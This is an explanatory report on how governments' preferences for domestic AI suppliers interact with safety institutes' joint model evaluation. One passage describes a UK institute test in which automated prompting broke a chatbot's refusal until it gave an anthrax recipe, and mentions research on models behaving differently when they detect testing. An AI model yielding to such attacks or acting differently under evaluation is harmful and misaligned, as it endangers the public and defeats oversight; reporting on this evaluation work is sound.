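# National procurement preferences for AI and their effect on shared safety evaluation

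## How governments buy AI and how safety institutes test it

Public procurement is the buying of goods and services by public bodies under set rules. Governments now buy AI this way, from chat assistants for office staff to software for hospitals and armies, and many say they would rather buy it from domestic suppliers. A domestic preference is any rule or habit that gives a supplier an advantage because it is located in, or controlled from, the buyer's own country. Over the same few years, governments have founded AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced AI for dangers, and ten jurisdictions have linked theirs in an international network. Purchasing and testing have separate rules, budgets and staff, but both involve the model, the trained system underneath an AI product, which a ministry wants to use and whose capabilities an institute wants to find out.

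### How a tender works

Most large public purchases go through a tender, a competition whose rules the buyer publishes before anyone bids. Suppose a tax authority wants an assistant that answers its staff's questions about tax law. It first writes a specification that states which languages the product must handle, what share of sample questions it must answer correctly, and where it may store data. These requirements can exclude products before any bids arrive. For instance, if the authority requires the software to run on its own servers, it rules out every model that developers offer only over the internet.

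The buyer first checks whether each bidder is eligible. A company may have to show that it is solvent, or that its staff hold security clearances, and a company that fails is excluded however good its software is. The buyer then scores the remaining bids by a published formula. Suppose quality carries 60 points and price 40, and a bid's price points equal 40 times the lowest price offered, divided by the bid's own price. Supplier A asks €1 million and earns 45 points for quality. Supplier B asks €1.25 million and earns 54. A ends with 40 + 45 = 85 points and B with 32 + 54 = 86, so B wins. Two extra points for A, on any ground the rules allowed, would have made A the winner.

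After the award, losing bidders can usually complain to a court or review body, and the winner signs a contract. Its terms set the supplier's duties for as long as the service runs, such as reporting security breaches or admitting inspectors. These terms matter more for AI than for desks or lorries, because the product keeps changing after the contract is signed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on the leading developers, points out that changes to the model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. A check at the time of award therefore covers the product as it stood that day, and only the contract can oblige the supplier to repeat it.

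Many AI purchases skip most of this sequence. A central purchasing body negotiates terms once and lists the product in a catalogue, and agencies order from it. The company that signs the contract often did not build the model, since many firms sell services built on other developers' models.

Governments buy so much that they can change what a market offers. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, public purchasing exceeds a tenth of national output. If a government insists on a version of a model that runs inside a closed data centre, the developer pays the engineering cost once and can then sell the same version to banks. Smaller public bodies, which lack the staff to write their own requirements, tend to copy those of larger ones.

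Brundage and colleagues want governments to use their purchasing power to promote AI safety. They propose making audits part of procurement, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence, and requiring developers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. Their reasoning is based on adverse selection, in which a careless developer makes much the same claims as a careful one but spends less on safety, and buyers who cannot tell them apart choose the cheaper. Requiring every bidder to pass an audit would remove that advantage. The effect depends on how much a developer wants the contract, though, and a company that earns most of its income from private subscribers can decline to bid.

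### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is structured testing of a model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes a test of safeguards at the UK's institute. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. To test a dangerous ability, the institute gave models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster. The institute also studies whether models notice that they are being tested and behave differently when they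 do, which would undermine the other results.

How hard the tester tries affects the result. Elicitation means drawing the best performance out of a model, for example by rewording prompts or giving it tools. If the four experts had stopped at the first refusal, they would have recorded the chatbot as safe. For this reason, the international network of institutes agreed that evaluators should fix the purpose of a test before building it, report what elicitation they did, estimate their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The network's principles, set out in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, also include testing in several languages, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

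Members could not agree on how much to publish. A full account of how to break a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as other evaluators. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods, with exceptions for the most dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons.

Developers run most of these tests on their own models before anyone else sees them [I need to verify]

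*(Correction: delete the unfinished sentence just above, which is a stray drafting note. The text continues here.)*

Developers test their own models and know them best, but they also want to sell them. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on a company's safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a release date. Outside testers are free of that pressure, whether they work for private firms, non-profit groups or governments. The UK and US institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

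An outside tester of a closed model needs the developer's consent for almost anything beyond what a paying customer can do, because the model's parameters sit on the developer's servers. Testing the model before release, or with its safeguards off, requires an agreement. According to Brundage and colleagues, these agreements are usually one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulatory power to demand more access. The Star reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The American institute also works by voluntary agreement, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*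 (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among its partners.

Some evaluators want to work inside the companies, but they would need the companies' permission. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask every frontier company to admit independent evaluators, leave them full editorial control and never make their pay depend on their findings.

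Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone with enough computing power can download the trained parameters and run them. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, both the American and British institutes assessed it. The British one, the AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. So, at least in hacking, the models an institute can test without permission trail the most capable ones, and the newest dangers are likely to appear first in models it needs permission to test. Downloading a model also reveals little about how its developer trained it or runs its own security.

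### The institutes and their network

The UK's institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own at the same summit and placed it in a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the EA Crux Project's unofficial wiki, *US AI Safety Institute*.

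The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has the second-largest AI industry, is not a member, although The Star counts both China and India among the countries that have formed similar institutes. Members obtain Chinese companies' models mainly by downloading them.

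In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* interpreted the change as a sign of the institute's focus on national security. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the institutes' international group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December, after a meeting in San Diego, with the UK as its coordinator.

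CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented this as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Most documents about the centre's work predate the change and use the old name, CAISI.

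The Network's new name fits its work so far, which has mostly been agreeing on methods. Members have run joint testing exercises, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's advice to evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable, improving elicitation step by step, and deciding which logs to keep. The guidance does not give any member testing rights.

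Members also want different things from the Network. UK AISI says its purpose is to inform governments, including allied ones, so that they can keep the public safe. CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers too, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives it the duties of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to secure US dominance of international standards. In March 2026 a presentation by NIST (2026) listed support for the adoption of American AI abroad among the centre's focus areas. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. One of the Network's largest members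 therefore has the job of promoting its own country's suppliers as well as testing them, regardless of purchasing rules.

Britain keeps these jobs more separate, though one budget announcement can cover both. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised both to "scale up home grown AI firms" and to protect the country from threats. The package includes an additional £120 million for UK AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

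That money will widen an already large gap. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. For CAISI the published figures disagree:

- $10 million, out of $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more.
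- $11 million in a June budget presentation by NIST (2026), which asked to raise it to $28 million in fiscal 2027.
- $15 million in operational budget, according to IFP, a think tank that considers the sum too small for the centre's tasks.

At the late October exchange rate, £66 million is about $89 million, so the British institute has between six and nine times as much funding as the American one, although most of the leading developers are in the United States.

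CAISI's position is also less settled. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The halt in publishing leaves the centre's partners abroad with fewer American results to read, for reasons unrelated to procurement.

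Are preferences for domestic AI splitting the use of models by country, so that few remain widely used across borders? If so, does that make it harder for the institutes to test models together, rely on one another's results and share reports of incidents?

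## What makes an AI system domestic, and the ways a buyer can prefer one

A ministry that wants to buy domestic AI must first decide what counts as domestic. This is fairly easy for a lorry, because customs officers have long-standing rules for tracing a vehicle and its parts to factories. It is harder for an AI service, because the company, its shareholders, the trained model, the older model it is often built on, and the data centre can each belong to a different country.

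Sellers often call their AI products "sovereign", which strictly means that a state or buyer can run them without depending on a foreign company or government. Few products on the market meet that standard. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) reviewed products sold under the label and found that most are built on foreign technology. Nvidia, the American chip designer, reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI, or 14% of its revenue.

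### Six tests of nationality

The simplest test is where the supplier is incorporated. A foreign firm can pass it by opening a subsidiary. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, belongs to German companies and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon wholly owns those companies. An ownership test depends on who ultimately owns the supplier. It needs a threshold, and the result in many cases depends on where that threshold is set, because AI developers raise money in several countries.

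The place of training is where the developer ran the computations that set the model's parameters. A buyer can rarely check this, and it has little bearing on whom the buyer will depend on afterwards. The origin of the base model matters more. Many developers fine-tune a model that another company published, which means they continue its training on their own data. The new model gets most of its abilities, and often its flaws, from the base model.

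A buyer can easily specify in a contract where the servers must be. This determines where users' questions and documents go, but a foreign government may still be able to obtain them. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can require a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt.

The remaining criterion is compulsion, meaning which governments can order the supplier to disclose data or stop the service. This became urgent in France in June 2026, when the US government temporarily cut off non-American users from Fable, Anthropic's most powerful public model. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026) quotes the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, saying that France should not depend on partners "capable of turning off the access tap". Hosting the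 model in a Paris data centre would not have preserved access, because the US order was addressed to the developer.

Preferences that use these tests fall into two main groups, origin rules and control rules. An origin rule depends on where an AI system was developed or produced, so training and the base model matter. A control rule depends on who owns or operates the system and which governments can compel them. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and a contract clause of the US General Services Administration (the GSA clause) both limit foreign control. A requirement that covers only server location fits neither group, since a foreign supplier can meet it by renting space in the right country.

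Three systems show how far the tests can diverge.

| Test | Mistral model on Microsoft's cloud | Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION | Cohere combined with Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | France for the developer, US for the host | Singapore | Canada, with a German business |
| Ownership | French founders, European and American investors | Public programme | Mostly Canadian by one estimate, with German and American investors |
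| Place of training | Mixed | China, then further training for South-East Asia | Not public |
| Base model | French | Chinese | Canadian and German |
| Servers | Microsoft's data centres, in a region the buyer chooses | Wherever the buyer runs it | The buyer's own, or a German cloud |
| Who can compel | France and the US | Singapore, for the fine-tuned version | Canada and Germany, and the US for American operations |

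### A European model on an American cloud

Mistral, a Paris company, is the French government's favoured AI developer. It sells its models directly, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google also offer them on their own clouds. A French hospital that uses a Mistral model through Microsoft is using a French model on an American service. Because Microsoft runs the machines, American authorities can order it to hand over the hospital's data or cut off the hospital's access.

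Technical safeguards reduce this exposure. Microsoft lets customers keep the encryption keys to their stored data outside its cloud, so Microsoft cannot read it. But a model has to work on readable text, so prompts need further protection while the processor handles them. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, a promise they would not need to make if no such order could reach them.

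The same model can also run on a French service. Numspot, whose founders include the telecoms company Bouygues Telecom and the software maker Dassault Systèmes, is preparing one for public bodies and regulated firms, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026). A buyer worried about compulsion therefore has to examine each deployment of a model. A rule based only on the developer would treat the Microsoft and Numspot versions alike.

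Mistral does not pass every test of a domestic supplier, even when its models run in France. American venture funds own part of the company. The objection in a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, that its main investors are non-European, is too sweeping, since the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025. Mistral also had help with its first model from CoreWeave, an American computing company, and from the operators of a supercomputer in Italy.

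### A national model with a Chinese base

AI Singapore, a publicly funded national programme, released Qwen-SEA-LION in November 2025. The model adapts Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to South-East Asian languages. A buyer would count it as Singaporean if the test were the developer's incorporation or ownership, but as Chinese if the test were the origin of the base model.

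Whether the Chinese government's power to compel Alibaba matters depends on what the buyer fears. The government cannot switch off a copy running in Singapore or read what users type into it, because a downloaded model works without its developer. But it can influence what Alibaba publishes next, and censorship or hidden weaknesses in the base model may survive later training.

South Korea ruled on a similar case. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national model with public support, and required them to develop it independently. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's leading search company, because its entry used an image-reading component with parameters from Qwen. Naver said the component was standard and replaceable. Qwen-SEA-LION would fail the ministry's standard, although it serves Singapore's stated purpose of better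 coverage of local languages.

Models with different national labels can also be built on the same base model, so anyone who counts them by label will overestimate how much the underlying technology differs between countries.

### A company with two homes

Cohere, of Toronto, and Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, both build language models for companies and governments. In April 2026 they announced plans to combine into a company that Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) described as "anchored in Germany and Canada". The firms call the deal a merger, but a source told the Canadian outlet BetaKit that Cohere, the larger of the two, was buying Aleph Alpha (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

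Cohere's description of its nationality changed during the negotiations. In April, Heise's *AI Collaboration* reported that the headquarters would remain in Toronto. When the two firms signed a definitive agreement in September, Cohere announced headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, with the Heidelberg office as a research centre. In a press release, Cohere (2026) also promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". The deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to close it before the end of the year.

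Ownership points to Canada, but less firmly than the early coverage suggested. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* put Canadian ownership at 90% and cast doubt on whether such a company qualifies as European. In October Cohere began a funding round of up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) lists the Canadian state, Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group among the backers. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026) reports that the Canadian government is putting in C$1.6 billion in return for a promise that the company will stay Canadian. If all that money buys ordinary shares at the reported valuation, the government will own about 4% of the company. A stake of that size carries few votes, so the government would have to rely on the wording of the promise to keep Cohere in Canada.

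Cohere passes most of the tests for a Canadian ministry. The choice is harder for a German ministry, because it can run the models on STACKIT, a German cloud owned by Schwarz Group, but a Canadian parent company will control the supplier. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, joked that the company has "German-Canadian citizenship". Heise noted that no standardised rules yet exist for taking European wishes about sovereignty into account.

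### Bans on named products

The strongest way to prefer some suppliers is to ban others. In February 2025 Australia's government ordered its agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from official systems and devices, citing security risks. A few days earlier, Taiwan had told its public bodies not to use DeepSeek. Several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers the same month, and the Czech government followed in July. Italy's data protection authority restricted the chatbot for the general public, but on privacy grounds and outside procurement.

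Such a ban gives domestic suppliers no special advantage. An Australian agency that may not use DeepSeek can still buy from OpenAI, and usually does buy from abroad, since Australia has no developer of comparable size. A ban also does not necessarily cover the model itself. The main worry was that DeepSeek's app and online service send data to China, which does not happen when an agency runs the downloaded open weights on its own machines. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted such local use. Officials drafting a ban therefore have to say whether it covers only a company's service or everything that anyone builds from its models.

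### Awards to a national supplier

A government can also choose a domestic company without a real contest, and France comes closest to this. Its armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. A framework agreement sets the terms on which many bodies can later place orders. According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, this one covers models, assistants and document-processing tools, and the ministry did not disclose its value. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service can also use it. Mistral said that the software would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune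 models on defence data.

Army Recognition mentions no rival bids and interprets the choice as an effort to avoid dependence on American suppliers. That makes a direct award likely, though a ministry can get the same result through a tender whose security requirements only one company can meet.

The civilian case is better documented. In November 2025 France's economy ministry agreed to finance part of a trial of Mistral's models by DINUM, the government's digital directorate. Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) commits up to €129,849 and specifies an assistant that uses Mistral Medium 3 or later. Under the agreement, the trial should guide purchasing decisions from mid-2026. On 16 June 2026 the government launched an assistant for about a million state employees, after 10,000 of them had tried it for several months, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique*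 (2026).

Accounts of the launch differ on who supplies the model. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* reported that the government had named no supplier, whereas Modern Ghana's newswire report identified Mistral. The trial agreement supports the second account. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) also describes a French model, which the state is imposing on its staff while forbidding them to use tools such as ChatGPT, to protect sensitive data. Modern Ghana gives the expected cost as about €700,000, or 70 cents per user, which looks too low to cover a heavily used service for long.

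The order of events gave Mistral an advantage that didn't depend on a written rule. DINUM tested one company's models, staff got used to them, and the results then informed the purchase. A competitor would have had to match a product that 10,000 officials already knew. In September the French government signed a further pact with the domestic software industry to speed up the state's adoption of sovereign products, according to DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA*.

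Germany also picks its partners early. Its digital ministry, BMDS, announced in November 2025 that France, Germany, Mistral and the German software company SAP would sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 and deploy selected applications in public offices between 2026 and 2030. The government is also to be an anchor customer of the combined Cohere and Aleph Alpha, meaning a large early buyer whose orders reassure investors and other clients. In both cases, Germany treats a company from a friendly country as an acceptable alternative to an American one.

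### Price advantages

Under a price preference, every supplier may bid, but the buyer evaluates domestic offers as if they were cheaper. China introduced a general version on 1 January 2026. When domestic and foreign products compete for a government contract, the buyer compares them with 20% deducted from the domestic products' prices, but still pays the full price if a domestic product wins.

In the tender described earlier, supplier A bid €1 million and scored 85 points, and supplier B bid €1.25 million and won with 86. If only A's product were domestic, the buyer would treat its price as €800,000. A would keep its 40 price points, while B's would fall from 32 to 25.6 (40 × 0.8 ÷ 1.25). A would then win by 85 to 79.6.

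The Chinese rule is based on origin. A product qualifies if it is made in China, even in a foreign-owned factory, and requirements on the share of Chinese components are to follow. The government designed the rule for manufactured goods. Its procurement catalogue lists software among intangible assets, which appear to fall outside the rule, so a language model probably gets no deduction, although the servers that run it can qualify for one.

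American models are absent from Chinese government offices mainly for reasons that would remain without the price preference. China has spent years replacing foreign hardware and software in state bodies under a separate programme. Developers must also register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

### Public money tied to public use

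Several governments pay for a national model's development and then become its customers. Other suppliers can still bid, at least formally, but the subsidised company has lower costs and a buyer inclined to favour it.

Canada invested C$240 million in a Cohere data centre project and then signed a memorandum of understanding on using the company's tools across the public service, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. Such a memorandum states intentions and normally doesn't oblige anyone to buy. The stake that the Canadian government agreed to take in October, however, will make it an investor in the company as well as a prospective customer. When Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan in April, the Canadian and German governments both promised continued support, according to The Logic.

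India subsidises computing power through its IndiaAI Mission. In April 2025 the government selected Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model. The agency behind India's identity system had already engaged the company for voice services. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Sarvam's selling point is that it processes Indian users' speech on Indian servers, under Indian law, with a model that understands their dialects. Its grasp of dialects could win a fair tender without any preference, because a product that handles local languages better deserves more points for quality.

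In South Korea's competition, the science ministry gives teams support such as computing power and data, reviews their models at intervals and drops the weaker ones. It wants the surviving models to serve public bodies as well as industry. Japan's economy ministry subsidises computing power for developers, and the country's Digital Agency has invited companies with domestic models to offer them for trial on Gennai, the AI platform it built for government staff. "Domestic" can be a loose term in Japan as well. Fujitsu, for instance, developed its Takane model with Cohere, from one of Cohere's models.

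### Hosting requirements

The weakest preference concerns only where and how the software runs. A buyer may require that data stay in the country, that local staff operate the service, or that the system have no connection to the internet. Foreign developers can often comply. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the American cloud companies' answers into three levels:

- The American company runs the cloud itself and adds technical controls over where data goes and who can read it.
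- A local company runs the cloud with American technology. In France, S3NS belongs mainly to the defence group Thales and uses Google's technology, while Bleu uses Microsoft's.
- Security-cleared local staff run a system on the customer's premises, cut off from the supplier's global network and in some cases from the internet.

Each level costs more than the one before and gives the American company less day-to-day control, but every level still relies on American software and its updates.

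Hosting rules can also contain stricter tests. SecNumCloud, the French state's highest security qualification for cloud services, caps non-European shareholdings in a provider at 24% individually and 39% collectively. A ministry that asks for SecNumCloud hosting therefore limits non-European control of the cloud company, but not of the model's developer. The French trial used this kind of infrastructure, supplied by the French company Outscale. The parliamentary question mentioned above included a complaint that the government had not disclosed where the full service would run.

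### Britain's agreements with American developers

The United Kingdom took a different approach in 2025, signing memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on using their models in public services, and another with Cohere. The agreements are voluntary and give none of the companies an exclusive right to sell. OpenAI's also provides for closer exchange of technical information with UK AISI, so the same document covers both buying and testing. France's plans for Mistral do not link the two in a comparable way.

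Britain does support domestic firms, as the Treasury's October announcement showed, but mainly with investment and computing power. Its reliance on American partners has led to a setback. In April 2026, OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, its planned British data centre project. Meinhardt and colleagues call this a sharp blow to the country's ambitions for sovereign AI.

### What trade law allows

The main international limit on these preferences is the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Government Procurement. It binds only the WTO members that have chosen to join. Every member of the institutes' Network except Kenya belongs to the agreement (France through the EU). China has been negotiating its entry since 2007, and India is only an observer.

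The agreement's central duty is non-discrimination. In the purchases it covers, a government must treat suppliers, goods and services from other parties no less favourably than its own. It may not penalise a locally established company for its foreign ownership, which rules out the plainest control rule, or penalise a product for coming from another party, which rules out the plainest origin rule. The agreement also forbids buyers from demanding local content in return for a contract.

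The duty has large exceptions. Each party lists the public bodies and services it opens to competition, and contracts below a threshold are exempt (€140,000 for central government purchases of goods and services in the EU). The agreement does not cover grants, loans or share purchases, so Canada may buy shares in Cohere but could not openly reserve an ordinary covered contract for the company. The agreement also does not protect countries that have not joined it, so Australia breached no duty under it when it banned DeepSeek. An equivalent ban on an American or French developer would need a justification.

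The usual justification is security. The agreement lets a party take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in buying arms, or in procurement "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". France's military contract with Mistral fits this exception easily. An assistant that helps researchers fill in grant applications is much harder to describe as indispensable for national security. France could argue that such tools also hold sensitive state data, and that a foreign government has just shown it can cut off access. France would have a stronger legal case if it required every bidder, including French ones, to offer protection against foreign orders, and showed that the risk justifies the requirement. Even then, American companies could object that the condition excludes them in practice.

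No WTO panel has decided how far the procurement exception reaches. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review a security claim under the WTO's main treaty on goods, which has similar wording. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security interests. Enforcement is also weak. A government that loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A rejected bidder can complain to a national court or review body, but it risks antagonising a potential customer.

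## The United States: from American-only AI to limits on foreign control

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a US agency that buys the best model usually buys a domestic one even when no rule requires it. Rules on origin matter more when an American company sells a product that contains a foreign model. In 2026 the federal government wrote three versions of a contract clause covering such products, each with different rules for them.

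### A preference without a definition

The preference goes back to a memorandum of 3 April 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-22. In it, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told agencies that it is federal policy "to buy American" and, within the law, to make the most of AI "developed and produced in the United States".

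M-25-22 states the policy in one sentence and does not define American-made AI. If a company wrote its software in California, started from a Chinese base model and trained the system on rented computers in Norway, an official could not tell from the memorandum whether the result counts. Older law is little help, because the Buy American Act of 1933 is based on where a product was manufactured and how much of the cost of its components is domestic, and Congress exempted commercial information technology from it two decades ago. M-25-22 also gives domestic bidders no price advantage or extra points, and sets no minimum share of American purchases.

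The memorandum applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, or common products in which AI plays a minor role, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It also does not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract does not call for it. Until a standard contract clause existed, each agency had to decide for itself what the policy required.

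### March 2026: American systems only

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Multiple Award Schedule, the main federal purchasing catalogue, and writes standard terms for the companies listed in it. In March 2026 it released a draft clause for AI contracts, 552.239-7001. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to "use only American AI Systems" and prohibited foreign systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Most of its nine pages dealt with other matters, such as data ownership, the government's right to test the model and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

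These two requirements use different tests. The draft used the memorandum's words to define American AI systems as those developed and produced in the United States, which is a test of origin. The ban on components added a test of control. If Cohere trained a model in Texas, the model would arguably pass the first test but would fail the second because a Canadian company controls it.

The draft did not define a component either. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, interpreted the ban as covering every part of a system, including foreign open-source parts. Under that interpretation, the ban would cover a lot of software, because developers all over the world contribute to the open-source software that AI companies use to train and run their models.

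The ban also treated allies and adversaries alike, excluding French models as well as Chinese ones, although the WTO procurement agreement protects French suppliers and not Chinese ones. GSA would have had to rely on the security exception to reject French suppliers for contracts under that agreement, even for routine office software. GSA postponed the clause after contractors complained, and rewrote it.

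### June 2026: a test of control

On 17 June, GSA opened the new version to comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The clause now applied only to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and only where they process government data. GSA asked commenters whether the clause dealt with the risk that changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" while the contracting company stayed the same. For example, an agency could have a contract with a firm in Virginia whose product depends on a model that someone abroad keeps updating.

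The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarised the criteria that replaced the March ban:

- A company incorporated in the US and subject to US law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model. Organisations under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government may not develop or operate its core components.
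- Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, are acceptable if they bring in no foreign control of this kind and no security risk.

The adversary governments are those on an existing Commerce Department list, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. France and Canada are not on the list, so the June text treated them differently from China for the first time. But a model that a French company both develops and operates would still have failed the first criterion.

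It is less clear how binding the criteria were. Contractors had to "maximize the use of" models that met them, which Jenner & Block describe as a softening of the March prohibition. The sentence about adversary governments was part of the description of what contractors should maximize, although it sounds like a ban. A contractor could therefore have argued that it was free to use a non-qualifying model when no qualifying one would do the job. A cautious contractor would probably not have done so, since a contracting officer might disagree after the work had begun.

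Both drafts also contained a disclosure rule that could affect models with no foreign parts. Contractors had to report whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules, and the June draft required 30 days' notice of any change planned for that purpose. An American developer that adjusted its model to satisfy EU law and sold the same version everywhere would have had to report the adjustment. The rule did not forbid such changes, but it gave developers a small reason to keep a separate version for the US government.

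### Why industry objected

The most detailed objection to the foreign-control criteria came from the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, SAP and Cohere. It argued that contractors often cannot trace where a model came from. A developer may fine-tune an open model, distil it (train a smaller model on its outputs) and release the result under a new name. Traces of the original may remain in the parameters, but the documentation often does not mention it. Contractors would have to analyse the parameters forensically, and even that might not reveal the model's origin. The draft also did not say how far back they had to trace it.

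This is a serious problem for a company that resells a product several steps removed from the original model. It is less of one for a company that downloaded Qwen and fine-tuned it, since that company knows which model it used. GSA could have required contractors to disclose the base models they knew about without asking them to trace every earlier model a product was derived from.

The Alliance also claimed that the clause would make an American system ineligible if its developer had started from an open-weight model. This claim goes further than the June wording, which told contractors to favour qualifying models and allowed some foreign components. The Alliance's complaint about the word "incidental" is more convincing. A base model supplies most of a product's abilities, so it is hard to call one incidental, and a contractor who relied on that exception would be guessing whether it applied.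 The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, raised a related case in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It asked GSA to confirm that code contributions from foreigners would not by themselves disqualify an open-source model maintained by an American organisation.

The Alliance also complained that companies might have to choose between studying foreign models and selling to the government. Companies routinely test foreign models to compare them with their own or to check them for safety problems, so the Alliance wanted an explicit exemption for tests on isolated systems that hold no government data.

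Many commenters also objected to the flowdown rules, which require a contractor to copy parts of the clause into its agreements with suppliers. This works badly for open models, because a developer that posts a model online usually has no agreement with the people who download it. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the shift to risk-based screening of foreign ownership but called the obligations on open-weight developers unworkable.

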